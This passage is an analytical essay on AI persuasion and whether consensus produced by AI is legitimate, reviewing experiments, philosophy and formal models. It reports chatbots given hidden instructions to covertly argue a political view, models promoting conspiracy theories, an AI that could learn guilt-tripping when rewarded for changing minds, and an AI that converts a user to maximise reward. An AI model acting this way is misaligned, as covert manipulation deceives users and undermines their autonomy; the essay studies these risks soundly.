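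Later trials mostly agree. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* tested people who believed conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Trump. Two months after talking to an AI model, participants were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt, which the model could not have discussed with them. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a lasting fall in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs and warmer feelings towards Jews, which are closer to a change in moral attitude.

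Opinions on politics have been less stable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up of these experiments. Immediately after the conversation, AI had moved people by 12.9 points and expert human persuaders by 7.3. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of AI's effect remained, or about 15%. The remaining human effect, 0.4 points, was too small to distinguish from zero.

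| Subject | Source | Shift immediately afterwards | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | 16.8 points | No measurable fading after 2 months |
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues | About 9 points | 36–42% after 1 month |
| US presidential candidates | Vargiu and Nai | 2–3 points | About a third after 1 month |
| AI compared with expert humans | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

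One possible explanation is that someone who has seen good evidence against a conspiracy theory has little reason to believe it again, while news and friends keep pushing people back toward their earlier political opinions. Moral convictions could follow either pattern. A dissenter whose friends are also dissenters would hear the old arguments again soon after the conversation.

### Opinions and actions

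A minority view spreads mainly through people who act on it, and AI's effects on action do not follow its effects on opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which AI models talked to 14,779 UK adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects like nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

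The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. In the first study, the correlation between the two effects was almost zero (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second study, focusing on information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best approach, a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies.

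Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Getting existing supporters to act would help a dissident movement, which needs sympathisers to stop waiting for others to go first, as in Granovetter's model. The majority wants the 3 million to stay at home, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI could talk people out of acting. They also warn that the result may not apply to actions more demanding than signing a petition.

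### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of this research, participants received money to discuss a political subject with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve by giving an ordinary chatbot secret instructions. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a choice of two commercial models, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment at random in one of three groups:

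- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit the conversation. The researchers paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

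After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues cite an average shift of 0.45 across nine trials on conspiracy theories. They also estimated that, in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21 voters in 100, while covert argument would have moved about 1 in 100, too few to distinguish from none.

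The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised that share to 60% by the end.

Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.067 standard deviations on those who heard it because of the instructions, which is less than a fifth of 0.36. Low exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of passing remarks cut it about another fivefold. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on UBI in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up UBI heard more of these remarks but were no more persuaded.

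The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to make a covert remark within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36. Velez and colleagues also dropped a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so the experiment does not show how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

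A company that wanted a larger effect would have to have its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and people would be more likely to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Outside auditors could also find the slant by asking a chatbot the same questions at intervals. Most people also do not talk to chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections.

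The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do, because it covered only one issue and used models without special training in persuasion. But it may also overstate the effect, because the researchers picked an issue on which people were easier to persuade and paid them to keep chatting. The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change many minds covertly while its users were free to talk about something else.

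### Conversations people cannot refuse

Unlike a company, a government can require people to talk to an AI system to get something they need, such as a school certificate, a benefit payment or a court hearing. Persuasion in such a conversation is compulsory. It could be either open, meaning people know that the AI is meant to change their minds, or covert, meaning they do not.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues resembles a school assignment with a hidden slant. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some used a version instructed to present social media favourably, and others used a balanced one. Setting the topic removed the main obstacle to persuasion, and the slanted version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert remarks about UBI. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.101 standard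 deviations remained.

Suppose the government of the country of 10 million made each of the 3 million dissenters have one open conversation, and it changed as many minds as the one about UBI:

- Open conversation: 21% of 3 million = 630,000 converts
- Covert remarks: 1% of 3 million = 30,000 converts

The open conversations would leave 2.37 million dissenters, or 23.7% of the population, just below Centola's 25% threshold. But if the effect faded to 15% of its original size within a year, as in the longest follow-up, only about 95,000 of the 630,000 converts would stay converted. The government would have to keep repeating the conversations. About 225 full-time staff could talk to each of the 3 million for nine minutes once a year, but weekly conversations would take nearly 12,000. AI would make this much cheaper, though these experiments do not show whether the effects of weekly conversations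 would add up.

The figure of 630,000 is probably too high for a strongly held moral view. In the conspiracy experiment, belief fell by only about 6 points among people who considered the theory most important to their view of the world. But Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, those with the strongest beliefs changed their views the most.

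Dissenters would also know who was running the system. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas people forced into a conversation may resent it. Some would pretend to agree. A claimant in a benefit office has an obvious reason to do so, so the government might count many people as converts when they had only learned to hide what they thought. Whether even sincere agreement obtained this way would have any authority is a separate question.

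However, the main experiments tested adults for a few minutes or at most a few weeks, while a school has children for a decade or more. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic half a century later than Germans born before or after them. The difference was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so the propaganda seems to have worked best where it matched what people around the children already believed. The children of the 3 million dissenters would hear views at home that contradicted their AI tutor's, which might protect some of them.

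AI could help a majority win over dissenters even when the majority is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models told to argue for a theory substantially raised belief in it, and participants trusted them more than the models that argued against it. Requiring the models to be accurate made them much less persuasive, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. A government that trained its own model could leave out both the accuracy requirement and the refusals.

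In the same experiment, a later correction reversed the rise in belief. Vargiu and Nai also point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages. If the dissenters had their own AI system, it could answer the government's arguments and make their case to the 7 million. Predicting how two such systems would affect opinion over several years is much harder than predicting the effect of one conversation. If the government allowed only its own system, most people might never hear corrections to what it told them.

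## Whether agreement produced by AI is legitimate

Suppose the AI system in the country of 10 million makes no threats. It talks to the 3 million dissenters for several years, and by the end 99% of the country agrees with the majority. Whether this agreement is legitimate, meaning that it entitles the government to treat its policy as settled, depends on how people came to agree.

Manufactured consensus is agreement that someone brings about by deliberately shaping opinion, and that people do not reach by their own deliberation. Election campaigns and anti-smoking advertisements also shape opinion deliberately, so it is hard to say when people have stopped deliberating for themselves. Take a dissenter who opposes letting doctors help patients die, because she fears that relatives will put pressure on disabled people. The system could change her mind in three ways:

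- Full evidence: it gives her true arguments on both sides and answers her questions honestly.
- Selected evidence: everything it tells her is true, but it leaves out the cases abroad in which safeguards failed.
- Personal pressure: it knows from her messages that her father died in pain and that she feels guilty about it, and it brings him up every evening until she gives in.

### Rawls on why free people disagree

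The philosopher John Rawls would have found 99% agreement suspicious if it covered people's whole outlook on life. In *Public Reason Revisited*, he treats conflict between reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines as the normal result of free institutions. Honest people weigh mixed evidence differently, partly because they have lived different lives. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains his conclusion that uniting a society on one such doctrine requires using state power to oppress its rivals. His example was medieval Catholic Europe, which he thought had needed the Inquisition to preserve its shared faith.

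Successful AI persuasion would test this claim. If a system united a country on one doctrine without threatening anyone, either Rawls was wrong about where free reasoning leads or the persuasion was itself an oppressive use of power, and the agreement alone would not show which explanation was right.

Agreement on assisted dying would not refute Rawls, because free societies do settle single questions. Almost all Americans now think slavery was wrong, and nobody has to force them to think so. Rawls himself hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different doctrines support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. If the former dissenters instead all gave the same reasons in much the same words, they probably took those reasons from the system. That would be a reason to look closer, but not proof of anything improper, since a decisive argument can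 also convince everyone in the same way.

### Power that shapes what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of having power over people. A group can win an open conflict, as the 70% do when they outvote the 30%. It can keep an issue off the agenda, so that no vote takes place. Or it can influence what other people believe and want, so that they never object. Lukes thought the third could be the most effective, and it is also the hardest to detect.

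He found some evidence for it in a study of air pollution by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. East Chicago and Gary were neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel had founded and still dominated, waited until 1962. The company had hardly needed to argue against controls. Without East Chicago for comparison, Gary's residents might have seemed content with the pollution.

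A similar country without the AI system could serve the same purpose. If 30% of its people still opposed assisted dying after reading the same evidence, the system probably produced the agreement in the first country. But Lukes was concerned with power that works against people's interests, so someone has to decide what the dissenter's interests are. The majority would say it had helped her see her own interests.

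Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would do it no harm. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it cannot have them, so its opinion cannot justify keeping them out of reach. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

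A dissenter might stop minding a policy because she believes it will never change. This could happen even after she has heard all the evidence, and she might sincerely say that the arguments had convinced her. Agreement is therefore better evidence of persuasion while the law can still change. If support fell as soon as the government announced a real chance of repeal, some of that support was probably resignation.

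### When persuasion becomes manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often because the person does not notice it. The second defines it as trickery, which gives someone a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. The third defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. The table applies these theories, along with those of Lukes and Elster, to the woman who opposes assisted dying.

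| What could be wrong | Full evidence | Selected evidence | Personal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over wants (Lukes) | Little, unless the system also controls which questions people discuss | Yes, if the omissions lead her to act against her interests | Yes, if giving in is against her interests |
| Adaptive preferences (Elster) | Only if she agrees because the law seems permanent | The same | The same, and exhaustion makes resignation more likely |
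| Bypassing reason | No | Partly: she reasons, but cannot see what is missing | Yes, if she does not know why the system keeps mentioning her father |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if she ends up with a false picture of the risks | Yes, if she has no good reason to feel guilty |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |

Selected evidence is the hardest case, because nobody can mention everything. A fair summary leaves out only what would not matter to the listener. The system omitted the failed safeguards because they would have mattered to her, which it could have predicted from the worry she had stated.

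The problem with using her father's death to pressure her is that the memory was chosen because it weakens her resistance, and repeated after she had already considered it. Appealing to emotion is not wrong in itself. The Golden Rule, which the Germantown Quakers used against slavery, asks people to imagine how an action would feel to its victim, and few philosophers would call that manipulation. Her father's death is also relevant to assisted dying.

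An AI system may not intend any of this. If a developer rewarded it for changing minds, it could learn to use guilt because guilt works. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method shows people real reasons. This seems the most useful account for AI, because investigators can check what a developer rewarded without settling whether a machine has intentions. It would cover a system trained only to pick the replies most likely to change someone's mind, even if every reply were true.

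### What a country loses when nobody disagrees

Giving full evidence avoids almost every fault in the table. But Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who never hear a serious challenge to a belief, even if it is true, forget the reasons for it and eventually lose much of its meaning. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely professed that the poor were blessed but did not live by that belief.

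Suppose the majority is right about assisted dying, and its law contains safeguards because dissenters worried about disabled patients. Thirty years after the last dissenter changed sides, officials might see the safeguards as pointless paperwork and drop them.

Mill accepted that people would stop disputing more and more questions as knowledge grew, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for live opponents. He admired the Catholic Church for hearing a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. AI could play that role on any subject, at any time. But Mill also wanted people to hear arguments from those who actually believed them. Believers press a case even when others have stopped caring about it, whereas an AI on a phone argues the other side only when someone asks it to.

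Agreement is also worth less as evidence when it has a single source. Suppose n people each estimate something, every estimate has the same error variance v, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent people it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgments the group is worth:

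n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A million people with r = 0.01 count as about 100. Adding more people hardly raises that number, because it can never exceed 1/r. All 10 million citizens would also count as about 100 at r = 0.01, as about 1,000 at r = 0.001, and as only about 10 at r = 0.1.

If each independent judge has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time, but a majority of 11 is right only about 75% of the time. Although the formula is exact only for averages and gives a rough estimate for votes, the loss of accuracy is clearly large.

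Here r measures shared mistakes, not agreement. People who read the same newspapers already share some mistakes, and a single AI system that gave everyone the same arguments would probably add more. The agreement of its 2.9 million converts would then be little better as evidence than the system's own judgment. If that judgment is excellent, the government should defend its policy with the system's arguments, not with the number of people who accepted them.

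Using several different AI systems might help prevent artificial agreement. In the simulated policy debates in *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), AI agents assigned different values drifted into "artificial consensus". Running each set of values on a different language model significantly reduced this in both scenarios tested. But an earlier study of debates about questions with correct answers found no such benefit from mixing models, and neither result shows how people would respond to several competing systems.

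### The case for persuading people

People persuade each other all the time, and the minority views that later became consensus spread partly because somebody argued for them. If the 30% hold a view that causes great suffering, and a true argument would change their minds, choosing to withhold it lets the suffering continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness and failing to offer helpful advice, such as by letting a drunk friend drive home, as vices at opposite extremes.

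Some defenders of persuasion add that influence is unavoidable. A doctor must describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients respond differently to the two. An AI system must likewise mention something first. The encyclopedia replies that this does not make all influence acceptable, just as the unavoidable bumping in a crowded subway car does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival candidate out of the door.

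A stronger defense is that critics may insult the people they want to protect, because dismissing 2.9 million changes of mind as manipulation implies that those people could not judge an argument for themselves. An old elite could make the same charge against any popular movement it disliked. Critics should therefore have to point to a particular fault, such as a hidden omission, rather than just the size of the shift. Given full evidence, the defense seems right about each individual conversion, but it does not answer Mill's worry or the problem of shared mistakes, because both concern the whole country.

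### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that looked for agreement without arguing for a side. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can justify decisions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

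Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to simulate an election. The group ranked the statements it received, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

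In a direct comparison, people preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had training and a cash incentive, but they were not professionals. In the main experiments, the larger side's lead within a group grew by about eight percentage points. One person joining the larger side in a group of five increases its lead by 40 points, so this is roughly equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

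Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36, more than their share, in the revised ones. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with the majority growing in 29–32% of divided rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved simply because more of the statements favoured the majority view, so the movement may reflect good arguments. Participants gave their final opinions immediately after the session, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted.

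In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly therefore produced a new majority on asylum. A system designed to serve the old majority would not have needed to look for a new one.

Critics have mostly objected to making agreement the goal. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas accepted disagreement as a possible outcome of discussion, whereas the machine must always produce a winning statement. Participants never argued with each other, and an AI model generated the questions from examples the designers had written. The designers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. This resembles the control over agendas that Lukes described, although Palomo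 Hernández accepts that a group could use the machine on its own questions. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers adds that people on the losing side of an algorithm's decision have no standing to challenge the choices built into it.

Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated these objections, noting that people might endorse a statement as a fair account of a continuing disagreement without giving up their own view. That possibility makes it harder to say what the endorsements measured. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment cannot distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who accepted wording vague enough for everyone. It proposes checking whether participants had taken in each other's reasons, which seems fair. The experiment also had no group that discussed the questions face to face, so it cannot show whether the machine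 did better than ordinary conversation.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. They suggest building fairness into the rule that combines the predicted rankings, for example by giving minorities extra weight. In the country of 10 million, the government could change the same rule to give minorities less weight.

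### Tests of how people came to agree

A government that wanted its 99% agreement to be legitimate could submit the process to several tests, the simplest of which is disclosure. The system would tell people who runs it, what it is meant to make them believe and which personal information it is using. Honest persuasion could still work under this rule, since the open conversation about universal basic income changed far more minds than the covert remarks. But disclosure would not stop nagging or guilt trips, which people usually recognise and sometimes give in to anyway.

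Equal access would give the dissenters an AI system as capable as the government's, with as much time in schools and on people's phones. Designers would have to choose between giving the same computing power to each citizen and giving it to each side. Equal shares per citizen would leave the majority with 2.3 times as much as the minority. Equal shares per side would give their arguments a fairer hearing, but would require a rule about how many people must hold a view for it to count as a side.

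Another test is to reverse the system's instructions. Researchers could recruit volunteers with no firm view on assisted dying and have the system argue for it to half of them and against it to the other half. If the system convinced 90% of each half, its success would reflect its skill and give almost no evidence about which view was better. If it told both halves the truth and convinced 90% of one but 30% of the other, the difference would be some evidence for the view that convinced more people.

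The last test is whether people would endorse the process once they knew about it. Researchers could choose 1,000 of the 2.9 million converts at random, show them everything the system had left out and how it had used their personal information, and let them talk to people who still disagreed. If 300 went back to their old view, about 870,000 conversions nationwide probably depended on something hidden. With the 100,000 who never changed their minds, the real minority would be nearly 10% of the population.

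Asking people whether they approve of how an AI persuaded them works as a test of legitimacy only if they can still judge the process independently. Someone who had learned from the same AI since childhood what counts as a fair argument would probably approve of how it had argued. The government would therefore need to run the test early, while most of the people it had persuaded were adults who had formed their standards without it.

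## Serving today's majority or the majority it could become

An AI system can slow changes in people's values without arguing for anything. Suppose a woman in the country of 10 million has used the same personal assistant for ten years. It drafts her letters, picks her news and plans her donations according to its record of what she cares about. When she begins to doubt an old view, the assistant keeps acting on that view until it updates its record, and its suggestions keep drawing her back to it.

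### How an assistant can hold its user back

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, describe this effect with a mathematical model. It has three main quantities:

- V is the set of values the user holds now.
- M is the assistant's record of those values.
- E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current social conditions, which the paper calls the environment.

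At each step, the record and the user both move:

change in M = λ × (V − M)

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, α is how strongly its behaviour draws the user towards that record, and w is how quickly the user learns from social conditions. The full model adds the influence of friends and small random changes.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed, v. In the long run the user and the record move at that speed too, but some way behind. The record has to trail the user by v/λ, because it moves only when there is a gap to close. The assistant therefore draws the user back by αv/λ at every step. To keep up despite this, the user has to learn faster, and in this model people learn faster only when they are further from E. The user ends up trailing E by

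lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × v

At the paper's default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 20 times the speed of change if the assistant has no influence (α = 0), 40 times at α = 0.1 and 120 times at α = 0.5.

The user would be unlikely to notice. Her distance from the assistant's record is v/λ, or ten times the speed of change, however large α is. If E moved steadily by 0.002 a step and α were 0.5, she would be 0.24 away from E but only 0.02 from the record. People in the model decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches them, so she would rely on it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". A flattering assistant could hide even the small gap between her and the record.

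This is a delay, but premise 5 requires something permanent. If E jumped once and then stayed put, the record would catch up and the backward pull would disappear. If friends and random changes are ignored, the model's equations imply that the user would cover half the distance in about 14 steps at α = 0 and about 80 at α = 0.5.

The delay grows if institutions follow public opinion, because slow citizens then make for slow institutions. Let κ be the rate at which institutions move E towards the average citizen's values, and let v now be the speed at which outside forces such as new technology would move E by themselves. The long-run speed of change is

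v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

If κ is also 0.05, society changes at half the outside speed when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", though even then change never completely stops.

In the model, each assistant follows its own user. A system built for the 70% would keep one record of the majority's values and draw the dissenters towards those values as well. Tomašev and colleagues consider a similar case, in which developers write the same values into every assistant. This makes different groups more alike even when their members have little influence on one another.

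### What the model counts as adaptation

The most important assumption is that E is the best set of values to hold, where "best" means most useful for getting along under current conditions, not morally right. Tomašev and colleagues say that their model cannot be used to distinguish a harmful shift from a good one, and that attachment to older values might protect people if a society began to abandon human rights. By the model's standard, a German in 1935 who still held the values of 1925 would be badly adapted, as would the Germantown Quakers who opposed slavery in 1688.

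The paper proves that users do best when α is as close to zero as possible, but the proof assumes that E is always worth catching up with. If E is moving towards something worse, lagging behind it is a benefit.

The model also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that nobody is born or dies. Its settings are assumed and its steps have no particular length, so it cannot show whether the delay would last a month or a century. It does give good reason to think that an assistant working from a record of past values would slow changes in its user's values, whatever their direction, and that faster updates would shorten the delay. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 times the speed of change to 40 times.

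Tomašev and colleagues also suggest reducing α whenever a user falls far behind E. To do this, designers would have to estimate E using a substitute measure, and a government that chose the measure could treat its own policy as the values everyone should catch up with.

### When AI learns from people it has taught

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a shared mistake could become permanent. In its model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person has some evidence of their own. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats the report as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they had told the AI. They become more confident, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

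Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and b the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group almost certainly fails to reach the truth if

n × a × b > 1

and otherwise gets there in the end. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for failure. Good evidence keeps arriving, but confidence in the wrong answer grows faster than the evidence against it.

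For 10 million people, weights of little more than 0.0003 would meet the condition. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. If the AI simply averaged everyone's beliefs, a would be 1/n and the condition would become b > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves. That is much more demanding, though some people might meet it on technical subjects. The model also assumes that nobody takes into account that the AI has learned from them.

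Qiu and colleagues then simulated the cycle with 100 agents played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their views. On every subject, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. Since the same model played all the agents and the authority, its biases may explain some of the agreement.

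Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT models, measuring how varied the ideas in users' messages were. On moral, political and religious subjects, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know what caused the drops. People may also ask a chatbot about a narrower range of subjects without holding a narrower range of opinions.

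### Telling a change of mind from noise

Updating an AI system's record quickly reduces the delay but also means reacting to answers people did not think very hard about. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children depended on them, how many years a transplant would add to their lives and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which came up twice. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

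On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. AI models made more errors predicting the choices of the least consistent people than those of the most consistent. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when one model learned from everybody.

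Suppose each of the 10 million people gives their usual answer 90% of the time. Two surveys a week apart would then record about 1.8 million changed answers even if nobody had changed their mind. A few thousand people with new doubts would be impossible to pick out. A system that followed every changed answer would mostly be following noise, and one that waited to see whether changes lasted would be slow to detect the start of a real shift.

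Some participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from people's choices alone and need to ask for their reasons. The study lasted only days and asked members of the public to make hypothetical decisions, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over decades.

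### Jefferson and Madison on binding later generations

Even a perfect record of people's values would not settle whose values should count. Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead had no claim. In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that each generation may use it but must not leave debts on it for the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and took it as the limit on how long a generation's decisions could bind anyone. He called enforcing a law for longer than that "an act of force, and not of right". With today's longer lives, the same calculation would give roughly 30 to 35 years.

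Jefferson did not think it was enough for later generations to be able to repeal a law, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a majority from getting its way fairly. An AI system could remove some of these obstacles by asking everyone in the country what they wanted. But it could also have spent 19 years shaping the people who would vote on whether to keep the system.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that a constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government. Property rights would also become uncertain as each deadline approached. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that some debts, such as those taken on to fight off an invasion, benefit people not yet born. An AI system might be one of those improvements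 if it had cured diseases or prevented wars.

Madison's solution was tacit assent, under which people are taken to accept the laws they inherit unless they openly object. This works only where people can object. If an AI system had made dissent dangerous or pointless, the silence of the 3 million would not be evidence that they agreed.

Madison also denied that majorities have a natural right to bind minorities. He thought majority rule rested on an agreement that everyone must in theory have accepted, and that the agreement could have required more than a bare majority. On this view, the 70% would have to explain why the other 30% would have accepted a rule that ended their chance of winning. Under Jefferson's argument, the 70% have the right to govern themselves for now, but not to build something that would govern their successors.

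### Serving preferences that AI can influence

An AI system could avoid being tied to people's past preferences by serving whatever they come to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is risky when the system can influence what people want.

In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one, which counts as −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If the AI's score is the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step, it totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI with no goal beyond satisfying Bob would therefore convert him if it planned three or more steps ahead, even though his original self would never have agreed.

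Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets for an AI whose user's preferences can change.

| Whose preferences judge the AI | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person's at the end | The AI may change people however it likes, since only the changed person judges it |
| The person's at each moment | The AI may turn people into someone easier to please |
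| The person's at each moment, looking no further ahead | The AI may use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may have almost nothing it can do |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only option that all of them accept |

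In the country of 10 million, judging by preferences at the start means serving today's majority, while judging by preferences at the end means serving whichever majority the AI produces. Serving present preferences can also make people worse off by their own later standards. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that served this ambition would push him into a life he would hate once he had it.

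After a generation of universal use, nobody would know what values people would have had without the AI, so it couldn't be judged by those values, even though that standard sounds fairer. Retraining the system at intervals may not help either, because Bob, once converted, would ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any target is free of these problems, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

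### Weighing past, present and future values

In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to make choices that will change the person making them. He compares a person to a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self temporarily in charge. The present self may give its own values somewhat more weight, but it owes something to its future selves, who will live with the decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an assistant trained only on its user's history gives no weight to future selves.

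In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the idea to governments. Under one well-known test, a government may steer people towards a choice if they would judge afterwards, with time and full information, that it had made them better off. Pettigrew imagines a government that steers someone who prefers a life without children into adopting one. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the adoption. The policy passes the test only because it changed the values of the person judging it.

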